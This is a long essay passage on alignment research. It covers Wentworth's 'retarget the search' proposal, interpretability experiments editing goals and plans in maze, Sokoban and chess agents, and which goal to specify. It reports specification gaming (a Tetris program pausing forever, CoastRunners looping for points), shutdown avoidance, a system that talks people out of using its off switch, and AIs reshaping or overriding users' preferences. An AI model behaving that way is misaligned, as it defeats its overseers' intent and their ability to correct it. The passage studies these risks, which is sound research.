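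*EVOKE* (2026), a method for training AI agents, relies on a similar division. Changing an agent's goal changes which effects of its actions matter, but not what those effects are. On a checkout page, the order button places the order whatever the goal is. The agent should press it if the goal is to buy now, and return to the cart if the goal is to revise the selection. Ordinary training usually shows the agent each situation with only one goal, so the agent can learn habits ("on this page, press that button") without using what it has learned about consequences. EVOKE therefore presents the same situation with different goals. This slightly qualifies Wentworth's argument, because although knowledge of the environment can be separate from the goal, a network may not keep them separate unless its training favors the separation.

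Changing only the target has worked in at least one kind of learned system. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) tested world models, which are networks that predict what will happen after each action, with planners that use those predictions to choose actions. When the planner was given a nearby target taken from recorded experience instead of the final goal, the systems reached goals that they otherwise missed, with no change to the models or planners. Again, people built the planner around the network, so nobody had to find a search inside it.

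The same work proves that a planner that scores plans by their distance from the final goal can get stuck even when all its predictions are perfect. For example, the way round a long wall may begin with several steps away from the goal. A search therefore needs suitable intermediate goals as well as the right final one, and anyone who edits the final goal must avoid damaging the intermediate ones.

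### Only the outermost call

Programmers say that a program "calls" a procedure when it runs the procedure on a particular input. Suppose a system's goal is to get a shipment of books abroad by Christmas, and it calls its search on that problem. To solve it, the search calls itself on finding a courier, and then again on comparing prices. The outermost call is the first one, and its goal is the only one that does not serve a larger goal within the search.

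Wentworth wants to retarget only the outermost call. If an engineer fixed every call to the same target, the search for a courier would become another search for a way to ship the books. That search would try to break the problem into parts, and each part would become the whole problem again. The system would never finish, so it must be able to set its own subgoals.

Shah considered a system in which one part formulates problems and hands them to a search subroutine, and asked whether retargeting meant replacing that part with a fixed concept such as "human values". He wondered why, if this could be done without crippling the system, training had not already installed a fixed concept of reward in the same way. Wentworth answered that the system needs to pose new problems to itself, that the search does much of the work of formulating subgoals, and that only the top-level goal should be fixed.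 Shah then agreed that a trained system could have this structure, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a smaller part.

Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether it would be easy to retarget an adult human, given a full understanding of the brain and the ability to edit it. Shah expected that it would not be. Wentworth expected that it basically would be, but that the result would be "something quite different from a human". He thinks most people live mainly by stored habits and rarely make full use of their search, whereas someone with a fixed top-level goal would pursue that goal and its subgoals single-mindedly.

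A person trying to ship books by Christmas doesn't steal a van to do it, and may never have considered the idea. If a network's restraint is also a matter of habit, it might not survive an edit that puts the rest of the network to work for one goal. The new goal would then have to cover many things that people don't normally think to mention.

### Wentworth's own refinements

Engineers will probably have to compose the target from the network's own concepts, so some targets will be easier to express than others. Wentworth thinks experiments would have to settle which, but he guesses that "user intention" or "human mimicry" would be easier than "human values".

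*The Plan* (2023) considers how an engineer might write a target into a network with existing tools. Its baseline is ROME, a technique that edits individual facts in a language model, for example by changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. An engineer would look for a simple component of the weights or activations that seems to correspond to a concept, and add a small correction to it. Wentworth does not think this is reliable enough. The components have several meanings at once, which he takes as a sign that researchers have chosen units that are easy to measure instead of the ones the network uses. He adds that even with a perfect account of the network's concepts, people would need a precise statement of their own to translate from, and he would like it to be mathematical.

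If engineers waited until training was over to edit the goal, they might already have a capable system with the wrong one. Wentworth therefore expects that they would have to retarget the search regularly during training, even when it is only partly formed. Further training could also undo an edit, since it changes both the search and the concepts that make up the target. Engineers may have little time to get this right, because, as Wentworth suggests in his follow-up post, a system's general abilities could improve rapidly once it acquires a general-purpose search, especially if it has already learned many useful heuristics.

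He would also prefer a target that fails gracefully. Corrigibility is attractive because a system that is roughly willing to accept correction might help people fix whatever they got wrong. A system with a slightly wrong idea of human welfare could have good reason, by its own standards, to stop them. The method does not answer the large question of which of these targets to choose.

### What Wentworth claims and what he concedes

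Wentworth claims that retargeting the search "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem". On his assumptions, that is nearly true by definition, because the engineer sets the system's target directly. Unlike in the mouse and cheese example, the engineer doesn't have to devise rewards or training examples that will teach the system the right goal. The claim holds only if the goal at the top of the search controls what the system does, with no habits left over from training to steer it elsewhere.

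He values the method mainly because it makes the remaining problem smaller. He complains that other proposals tend to be a "shell game" that moves the hard part of alignment from one black box to another. Retargeting removes one hard part and leaves the others easy to see, which makes it a good baseline even for people who don't expect it to work.

Outer alignment is one problem the method leaves unsolved, since somebody still has to choose a good target. Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. If the target were not quite right, he writes, it would be "game over". He also wants the system to be competent enough to cope with ontology shifts, changes in its concepts as it learns, because otherwise the target may lose its meaning. The method would therefore suit a system that is clever enough to preserve the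 meaning of its goal but not so powerful that a small mistake would be fatal. He gives no argument that this range of capability is wide.

Wentworth accepts that either of his assumptions could be false, and offers two consolations. If networks do not share our concepts, many of the more complicated proposals will also have problems. And if a system has no retargetable search, it may not be very dangerous. The second is weaker because it assumes that dangerous intelligence requires such a search, which he suggests only as a possibility.

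Shah thinks the complicated proposals have an advantage when interpretability is imperfect. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Even if the tools could show only which neurons were active, one debater might be able to point out that the other was thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting cannot use such partial information, because an engineer must first find the whole search and a good concept for the target. This is a strong practical reason to prefer other methods today, but it does not apply in the thought experiment, where everything in the network is readable.

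At the end of 2025, retargeting the search was still the last step of Wentworth's plan. He has mostly researched natural abstraction, which he considers the main bottleneck. *The Plan* still assumes that a general-purpose search exists.

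## Do trained networks contain a goal that can be replaced?

Retargeting the search requires a network that has a general-purpose search with a slot for the goal. In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah says he thinks the AI systems that matter probably won't be built that way. One reason is that the claim that intelligence works through a retargetable search is very specific, and people know so little about intelligence that any claim this specific should start with a low probability. The arguments for it seem to him too weak to raise that probability much. His other reason is that searching takes a lot of computation.

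### The cost of searching

A network that can do 10^15 calculations can't evaluate 10^100 plans and choose the best one. Shah finds it plausible that a network would evaluate ten plans, or even a million, but then most of the selection would happen in determining which plans to evaluate. An engineer who changed only how the network makes the final choice might not change its behavior much.

Considering more plans helps, but slowly. If the quality of the proposed plans follows a bell curve, the best of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations better than average and the best of a million about 4.9, so 100,000 times as many plans bring only about three times the improvement. If training has also shaped the proposals around the old goal, the edited network will pick the best plan for the new goal from a list suited to the old one.

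Wentworth objected that Shah seemed to be thinking of guess-and-check. Shah replied that he had A* in mind too, and described a network that is just an A* search. Its weights contain a rough map of possible states of the world, a list of broad actions, predictions of where each action leads, and one goal. The network identifies its current state, searches for a plan and takes the first step. Shah asked why training wouldn't fill such a network with shortcuts that work only for that goal, since it never has any other.

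Wentworth was describing a search that calls itself on smaller problems. Such a search needs methods that work for many goals, even if its top-level goal never changes. Shah agreed that his efficiency argument doesn't clearly apply to such a system. But he was still unsure where the system would store its concepts, which matters because replacing the goal requires an engineer to connect one of those concepts to the search. It also remained unclear whether training would produce such a network.

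The design of language models makes them somewhat less likely to learn an internal search. Most of them are transformers, networks in which information passes through a fixed stack of layers. *Searching for Search*, a post from 2022, points out that this limits how many steps a transformer can do in a row before producing an output. A layer also can't send its results back to itself. If a search needs to run the same procedure five times, training has to build that procedure separately in five places, which makes a search that calls itself harder to learn. On the other hand, a search can replace a great deal of memorised material, much as a short chess program can work out openings that would otherwise fill a book.

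The limit on steps applies to each output separately. A model that writes out its reasoning runs through all its layers again for each new word, with its earlier words as input, so it can do many more steps than a single pass allows. Today's reasoning models can therefore search much more than the models of 2022 could. But part of the search then happens in the text, so an engineer would have to work out how much of the goal is in the weights and how much the model writes out anew each time.

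### Shortcuts that serve the old goal

The five-by-five grid from the previous section can illustrate the problem with a leftover shortcut. The heuristic there was a formula that included the goal's position, so its estimates changed when the goal moved. A network that had only ever gone to the top right corner, (4,4), could instead store an estimate for each cell, such as 8 for the starting cell and 0 for the goal.

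Suppose an engineer moves the goal to the bottom right corner, (4,0), and leaves those stored estimates as they are. The steps taken to reach a cell still come to x + y, and the old estimate for that cell is (4 − x) + (4 − y), which gives

f = (x + y) + (4 − x) + (4 − y) = 8

All 25 cells tie. The search will still stop when it reaches the new goal, but nothing guides it there. With the right heuristic, it examined five cells. Now the number depends on how it breaks ties. If it always takes the cell that has waited longest, it spreads out evenly from the start and examines between 11 and 15 cells. In the worst case, it examines all 25.

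The gap widens quickly as the grid grows. On a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, a search with the right heuristic goes straight along the 1,000 cells of the bottom row. With the stale heuristic and the same tie-breaking rule, it examines about half a million cells.

An old heuristic can also point the wrong way. If the network had learned to go to the top left corner, (0,4), the sum would be

f = (x + y) + x + (4 − y) = 4 + 2x

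and the search would go through all 20 cells in the other four columns before trying any in the column that contains the goal.

Complete interpretability would reveal the stale numbers immediately, and anyone can work out the right ones for a grid. Shah worries about systems for which nobody knows the right numbers. An engineer might see exactly which shortcuts a network uses to run a profitable company and still not know what should replace them for a company that is supposed to do some good.

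Another commenter under Wentworth's post makes a similar argument about Stockfish, a chess program. Its search could in principle look for anything, but it is fast because specialised heuristics estimate whether a move is likely to win the game. It can also use endgame tables, which list the results of positions with few pieces left. The commenter imagines giving Stockfish the goal of maximising the largest number of pawns it ever has. (A player starts with eight pawns and can never gain another, so keeping as many as possible until move 40 would be a better example.) The heuristics for winning would no longer help, and someone would have to recompute the endgame tables from scratch.

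The commenter doubts that equally good heuristics exist for every goal. Where they do, finding them would probably take a separate learning process. Good heuristics tend to multiply a search's speed, so a general method would be much worse than a specialised one. The commenter compares the difference to that between shuffling a list at random until it is in order and using a proper sorting algorithm.

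This argument is strongest for chess, where the goal never changes. One person replying in the thread accepts that specialised systems will be faster at most of the tasks people train AI to do, but says the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe are general ones, which by definition can't depend so heavily on one goal. The commenter answers that general intelligence is uneven too. People are much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and find it easier to pursue status than to make large cubes of iron, although they could do either.

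The iron cube example also helps with Shah and Wentworth's disagreement about retargeting an adult human. A person who suddenly cared only about iron cubes would have to learn metalworking, and much of what they knew about other people would be of little use. So changing a person's goal could be easy, as Wentworth says, but they could take years to become good at pursuing the new one.

### Would a retargeted system keep up?

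If a retargeted system's only drawback is that it is slower, how much that matters depends on its competition. The Stockfish commenter expects even moderate competition to be a serious problem, because the gap would be much more than a factor of ten. The commenter compares it to the gap between a team that has only support vector machines, an older and much more limited kind of machine learning, and a team that has the training method behind modern neural networks.

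The other participant in the exchange expects less competition. Anyone with tools good enough to retarget one system could probably retarget all the important ones, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. That seems too optimistic about what companies would do. Complete interpretability would let every developer retarget its systems, but a developer that left its system alone would have the faster system.

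The commenter adds that a retargeted system would face the same difficulty as its makers when it trained networks of its own. Advanced systems will probably build specialised tools, as people do, for example by training further networks. It is easy to train a network to maximise something measurable, such as chip production, but a system with human values as its goal would have no better method than we do for training a network to pursue something it can't measure. It could be perfectly aligned and still lose to systems whose goals are easier to measure.

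### A belief, a plan or a goal

These arguments are about what training is likely to build. Researchers have also looked inside trained networks and edited what they found. To retarget a network, they need to locate the part that determines what its search looks for, which the 2024 post *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* calls the "thing that parametrizes the search". But an edit can change a network's behaviour without changing that part.

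A friend could make someone walking to a café turn left by changing a belief (the café has moved), a plan (the road on the left is quicker) or a goal (the library would be nicer). The turn looks the same in all three cases. But if the road on the left is closed, a person with a new plan will find another way to the café, while a person with a new goal will find another way to the library. Likewise, a network with a new final goal should make new plans to reach it when its first plan fails.

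By this standard, editing the cheese-seeking mouse from the first section gave it a new belief. Mini and colleagues described its network as retargetable in 2023, but the 11 channels they edited record where the cheese is. Writing a false position into them misleads the mouse about the cheese's location but doesn't change its goal of reaching the cheese.

The network also had at least two goals, the cheese and the top right corner, and the layout of the maze affected which one it followed. Mini and colleagues predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the straight-line and walking distances to the cheese from the point where the mouse had to choose between the two. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. The straight-line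 distance helped predict the outcome even after accounting for the walking distance. Nearby cheese apparently attracts the mouse even when the walls make the walk long, which is not how a careful planner would behave. More than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in other regions mostly showed the same pattern.

To measure how well their edits worked, the team removed the cheese, aimed an edit at each square in turn, and calculated how likely the mouse was to make the right move at each step of the direct path. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With a probability of 0.695 at each step, a mouse would have less than a 3% chance of completing a ten-step route without a mistake. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner, so the old attraction to the corner probably still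 affected the mouse's moves.

Complete interpretability would expose every part of this mechanism, but it wouldn't turn it into a single goal that an engineer could replace.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

The best evidence of planning inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small warehouse. The version researchers mostly use has four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Players have to think ahead because they can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost.

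The network has three layers, which it runs three times before every move. It has no built-in planner or model of the game. It solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, so people suspected that it had learned to plan, but rules of thumb might also have explained the improvement.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They used probes, small classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it later in the game and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes the network replaced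 a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the plan improved.

A probe can detect something other than what it seems to. In an example from *Searching for Search*, a probe that seems to detect whether the king is safe in a chess position may really detect how many pieces are left on the board. Bush and colleagues therefore also edited the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added vectors from the probes to the activations. These vectors marked the short route as one the player would never use and pointed towards the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the player took the long route and still solved the level.

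In levels with two routes for the player, editing the plan worked in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer edited. In levels with two routes for a box, it worked in 56–81%. Random vectors of a similar size worked in about 28–34% and 4–32% of cases, respectively. The network therefore uses the plan that the probes detect. After a successful edit, however, it still puts every box on a target, so the edit changes the plan but not the goal.

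In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) edited the network's plans in ordinary levels, including some of the hardest, rather than in specially designed ones. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. Their edits sent a box in the chosen direction about 49% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. Edits that would have left a box stuck against a wall tended to have no effect.

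When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually came up with a better plan and followed that instead. They suspect this was partly because they had edited only one square at a time, which left activations for other squares that contradicted the edit. An attempt to replace a goal could fail in the same way, because the network can rebuild the old plan from whatever remains of the old goal.

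In this work, the researchers found very little evidence that the network performs an explicit search. They could not find several plans in the network at the same time, or any value it used to compare them. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in that sense and may instead keep improving a single plan.

### How the box-pusher plans

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of the same network's mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They no longer needed probes, because many of the network's channels directly store a direction of movement. For example, high activity at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

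The planning works roughly like this:

1. The network activates a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Sets of weights extend these into paths, one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Other weights let a path turn when it can't go straight on.
3. A wall or other obstacle produces negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases it.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

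Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold paths. Erasing the information those channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by about 58%, compared with about 10% for the other 37. Four more separately trained networks had the same kinds of weights. The researchers could also partly predict the effects of editing the weights. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 helped the network keep longer paths, and it solved a 40-by-40-square level after training only on 10-by-10 levels.

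The competition in step 4 looks more like a search than anything the 2024 study found. *Searching for Search* had warned that a method will miss a network's options if the network doesn't represent them in the form the method is designed to detect. Failing to find a search, or a goal, is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't contain one.

Taufeeque and colleagues consider their network the first clear example of a mesa-optimiser that acts in an environment. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for a learned system that pursues a goal by reasoning internally. The network supports half of Wentworth's assumption, because ordinary training produced a planner. His assumption also requires the planner to accept a fairly broad range of goals. This one can plan for different arrangements of boxes and targets, but nobody has shown that it could plan for a different goal,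 such as keeping the boxes off the targets or lining them up along a wall.

Some of the network's preferences aren't stored anywhere as goals. The training reward included a small penalty for every step, which favors shorter routes, and the network generally prefers them. But the activity in the path channels doesn't measure length. Paths grow one square at a time, and the network takes the first one to connect, which is usually the shorter one. In an experiment that exploited this, the network took the longer of two paths. An engineer who wanted it to prefer scenic routes would find no stored preference for short routes to replace, and would have to redesign the way the paths grow.

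### Chess and language models

Sokoban networks are small, so evidence from much stronger systems would be more useful. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela, a strong chess program. Look-ahead seems to play an important part in how its network chooses moves. Some of the network's components appear to work out the consequences of future moves by tracking where each piece could go. Erik Jenner says that little is known about how the look-ahead works, and Bush and colleagues note that the study doesn't examine planning more broadly. The study also doesn't show that Leela could look ahead in pursuit of a different goal, which the argument about Stockfish would require.

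The couplet experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 provides evidence of short-range planning in language models. Steering the model away from its planned rhyme changed its plan but not its goal, since it still went on to write a couplet. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the translation of an instruction came closer to changing a goal, but that goal came from a single prompt and would not have lasted beyond the conversation.

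Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the most detailed explanations of large language models generally apply only to the prompt studied, while an explanation based on the weights applies to every input. They consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, have an internal goal that they optimise. An agent could carry out a long task by following the goal in its instructions and relying on thousands of learned habits about what a good answer looks like. Its developers could easily change the instructions, but the agent might have no lasting goal of its own in one place for them to edit.

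### Transplanting a goal

In a project described in two accounts, researchers directly tried to replace a final goal. *Searching for Goals* says Wentworth's proposal inspired the project. The researchers looked for information about the goals of a small agent in an open-ended toy world and tried to make it pursue different ones.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) did not find an explicit goal in its agent. Probes predicted the agent's goals no better from its activations than from what it could see in front of it. With no explicit goal to overwrite, the researchers could not control the agent in the way Wentworth describes.

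A cruder method worked. The researchers trained copies of the agent further on other objectives and compared the weights. They copied 500 to 50,000 of the changed weights into the original agent, replacing 0.01–1% of its 5 million weights. The original then did as well on the new objectives as the copies trained on them.

This comes closer to replacing a final goal than any of the other experiments, and it suggests that the difference between two goals can take up very little space. But the researchers had to train an agent to pursue the new goal and then move weights from it, rather than write the goal themselves. Those weights may contain new shortcuts as well as a new goal, which would explain why the agent that received them didn't have the problem the commenter predicted for Stockfish.

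*Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent has goal-dependent reflexes that can be at least partly retargeted, but no long-range reasoning that can be retargeted. So researchers have changed the final goal of an agent that barely plans, and the plans of a Sokoban network whose final goal stayed the same. Wentworth's method needs a network that makes long-range plans and will make equally good ones for a goal that somebody else writes in, and none of these experiments has produced one.

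Complete interpretability would show whether a particular network has a replaceable goal. If it does, an engineer could replace it. Otherwise, the engineer could still change anything in the network, but would have to know what the new shortcuts should be, and seeing the old ones wouldn't tell them. Engineers usually find that out through training. One reader of Wentworth's post suggests using interpretability to guide the training. Developers would watch the network until a search with a stable target appears, and if the target is wrong, go back and train again with changes meant to produce the right one. Each attempt might take fairly little compute, since the target could become visible long before training was over. Developers would still rely on training to produce the goal instead of writing it themselves, but they could check the result before anyone used the system.

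## Which goal should be written in?

Suppose an engineer has found a network whose goal can be replaced, and knows that the system will pursue any goal written in. The engineer still has to decide which goal to write. Ordinary programmers have always been in this position. They can read and change every line of their programs, yet they have still written goals they regretted.

### Programs that did exactly as they were told

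Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, describes software that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. One program infers what "winning" means from a person's play. It searches the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for numbers that tend to go up during the game, and ranks them so that a lower-ranked number counts only when two game states tie on every higher-ranked one. In a game like Super Mario Bros., reaching level 2 could count for more than any distance covered in level 1. A second program tries sequences of button presses and keeps the ones that raise these numbers the most. Murphy reports that the approach works on dozens of games without modification.

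In Tetris, the player fits falling pieces together to clear rows, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. The program stacked the pieces carelessly, and just before the last one would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed.

Anyone could read the program's goal without an interpretability tool, because it was a ranked list of memory locations. Someone who studied the list might even have predicted that the program would pause the game. But the list doesn't show what goal should replace it. Forbidding the pause button would only make the program lose, since the list doesn't capture what it means to play Tetris well.

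*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a trained system that played the racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Unlike the mouse that went to the corner, this system did very well on its reward, and the fault was in the reward itself.

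Even the goal of a small household task can be hard to write down. In a talk, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and is 99% sure that it is full. Another bucket might raise that to 99.9%, which adds 0.009 to the expected score. The flood subtracts nothing, because the score depends only on the cauldron. Matthew Barnett quotes the talk in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). A commenter there explains that the difficulty is in ranking all possible states of the world so that the top-ranked one has a full cauldron and no serious side effects, not in getting the broom to understand words like "fill".

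### Five candidates

The most ambitious goal is human values, which would require the engineer to write a rule that ranks any outcome by how good it is for people. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you have a device that grants wishes. You wish for her to be further from the centre of the building, and the device throws her out. So you add that she must be alive, then that she must not be badly burned, and so on. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thinks the full list of such judgements is finite but long, and that it can't be reduced to happiness or having children. In a later note, he says the story is about the complexity of what we would need an AI to value, not about what an AI could understand.

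How much harm it does to leave a value out of a goal depends on whether more of the other values can make up for it. Suppose a system has 100 units of effort to divide between health and freedom, and a life is only good if it has both, so that its value is one multiplied by the other. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. If the system's goal includes only health, it puts all 100 units there, and the value is 100 × 0 = 0. If the value were instead the sum of the two, leaving out freedom would do no harm, because every split would total 100. People who expect a goal that is slightly wrong to be catastrophic are assuming that many of our values multiply together, at least at the extremes. That seems right for being alive and having some say in one's life, though probably not for everything we value.

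A less direct goal is to do what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through, which is roughly Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The engineer would not have to list people's values, but would have to specify the reflection process: whose wishes count, what "knowing more" means, how long the process runs, and what happens if people still disagree at the end. A commenter on Barnett's post points out that people use words like "smarter" inconsistently and that most of the cases in question have never existed, so we would be hoping that the system picks the meaning we had in mind. Errors could also compound, because each round of reflection starts from the conclusions of the last one.

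A more modest goal is to do what the user means by a request. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, describes a system that sets out to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. The intended goal was to cure cancer without doing anything bad, and what counts as bad depends on a great deal of shared culture. The agenda calls the operators' intentions vague and context-dependent. A user can at least notice a misunderstanding and correct it, which is harder when a system is reorganising the world according to everybody's values. But a user may also intend something terrible, and a system with this goal would pursue it.

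It also gives the system a reason to work on the user. Armstrong and Mindermann give a small model of this. The system can leave a person alone, or it can turn them into someone who perfectly pursues a different goal of the system's choosing. Say that leaving them alone is worth 10 by their real preferences. After the change, their life is worth 9.95 by their real preferences and 20 by the planted ones, which are easier to satisfy. If the system gives even a 1% chance to the planted preferences being the real ones in that situation, it expects

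0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 9.95 ≈ 10.05

from changing the person, which beats 10. If the person makes mistakes, the system has an even simpler reason to intervene, since it could do better by their own preferences if it took over their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human". An engineer could try to rule this out by fixing the target to what the user wanted on the day of the edit, but then the system would ignore every later change of mind, including the sensible ones.

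With imitation, the engineer doesn't have to define what is good. He picks a decent person and writes "do what she would do here". The copy inherits her mistakes and, if it is faithful, her limits. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer to learn a person's goal when the system has to outperform people or cope with new environments, and those are the cases in which people most want powerful AI. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list by Yudkowsky of reasons to expect disaster, adds that words reveal only the surface of human thought, so a system can't simply copy the thinking underneath. Complete interpretability of the AI wouldn't reveal that thinking, because the missing information is in the person. An imperfect copy could match her in every familiar situation and differ in unfamiliar ones. Even with a perfect copy, nobody knows how she would behave with vastly more power than anyone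 has had.

The last candidate is corrigibility, or willingness to be corrected, which would leave room for a second attempt. The engineer would have to define who may give corrections and what counts as interfering with them. A system could satisfy a careless definition by leaving the off switch alone but talking everyone out of using it. Yudkowsky reports in *AGI Ruin* that MIRI looked for a formula describing an agent that accepts being switched off but doesn't seek it out, and never found a consistent one. Corrigibility is an odd goal to define because the system has to be indifferent to something that affects nearly all its other goals.

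### Why the two main routes fail differently

Yudkowsky sees two serious options. One is to build a system that wants exactly what we would want on reflection, so that it's safe to let it run the future without a human veto. The other is to build a corrigible system, which lets us stop it even though it doesn't want exactly what we want. He thinks both are out of reach, for different reasons, and that people talk themselves into optimism by switching between them. If told that human values are too complicated, they answer that the system only needs to accept correction. If then told that accepting correction is unnatural for a goal-seeking system, they answer that a system with the right values wouldn't need correcting.

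His objection to the full-values route is that what we want is too strange and complex to write by hand or to teach on the first try. There would be no second try, because such a system is designed not to accept interference.

A corrigible goal is much simpler, but almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because, as Eliezer Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He compares making a system corrigible to training it on arithmetic until it has grasped the general method, and then trying to get it to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555.

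Complete interpretability affects these objections differently. Much of the complexity objection concerns the data and learning method needed to teach a network human values. An engineer who edits the network doesn't have to teach it anything if it already represents the right target. The "first try" worry remains, because the engineer can predict what the edited network computes but not all the effects of its actions in the world. The engineer could also write in corrigibility, but would still have to find the formula for it first. Whether a system would keep such a goal is a further problem.

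Yudkowsky says he would accept a system that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also doesn't think the problem is impossible in principle, and guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His argument is therefore about what people know how to do now. The thought experiment adds complete interpretability to that knowledge, but not an understanding of which goal to specify.

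### Could we read the goal off people?

If nobody can write the goal down, perhaps a machine could infer it from our behaviour. Murphy's first program did this on a small scale when it inferred from a person's play what counted as winning. The general method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from a person's behaviour and looks for the reward they are trying to get.

People make mistakes, though, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that this causes more trouble than it seems to. They describe a person with two unknowns. The reward R says how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. What we see is the behaviour π:

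p(R) = π

To give the observer every advantage, they assume that it already knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation. It still can't recover R. Take someone playing Tetris fairly well. All of these accounts fit everything she would ever do:

- She wants to clear rows and is fairly good at it.
- She wants to lose, and always plans as if she wanted the opposite.
- She wants nothing, and would press the same buttons whatever she wanted.
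- She wants to press exactly the buttons that she does press, and is perfect at it.

The proof is that, for any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that produces that behaviour whatever reward it is given. That planner and reward together fit the behaviour, so no reward can be ruled out. An earlier theorem also implies that, whatever an AI does on her behalf, its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) is at least half the worst possible under some reward it can't rule out.

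Preferring simpler explanations gets rid of many results of this kind, but not this one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Even if the shortest program that generates her behaviour runs her real goal through her real planning, one can call that whole program the planner and set the reward to zero, which adds about one line. Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour must together contain enough information to produce it, so no pair can be much shorter than this one. The account on which she wants to lose is also about as short as the sensible one, because it differs only by two minus signs.

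The sensible pair is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to say how much of each action was a mistake. For example, in one experiment people offered more or less for goods depending on the digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people really wanted would need to get such details right for every bias. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the claim about simplicity also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. But the minus signs alone are enough to rule out simplicity as a guide, and counting running time as well as length doesn't help.

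An assumption about people does help, such as that they usually choose what they want when the choice is easy. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because observation can't supply them. We make them about each other all day, and mostly agree. Engineers also need them when they train language models on people's ratings. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that such training always assumes, openly or not, some model of how people's preferences produce their answers, and that a poor model risks a poor approximation of what they want. Their study tests whether people can be influenced to express their preferences in a way that better fits the model. This is a practical idea, but it also shows that the assumption isn't simply found in the data.

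### What access to a mind would add

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour. In their appendix, they use a hand of poker to consider what would change if we could also read a person's thoughts.

Alice holds two kings. With the cards on the table, she has a full house that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his manner, that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

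Her algorithm could reveal whether she is trying to win or lose. In one version, she works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it's above 0.5. In the other, she works it out from Bob's behaviour and calls if it's *below* 0.5, which shows that she is trying to lose.

This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" is one, and quantities in a brain aren't labelled. Suppose we delete the label from the second version. Alice computes some number from Bob's behaviour and calls if it's below 0.5. If that number is the chance that *Bob* has the better hand, then Alice is after money and thinks that confident players are bluffing. We have changed only our name for one quantity in the code, but her goal has reversed. We could check which it is by seeing whether the number tends to be high when she wins or when he does. But that assumes that her estimates are roughly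 accurate, which is an assumption about her planner.

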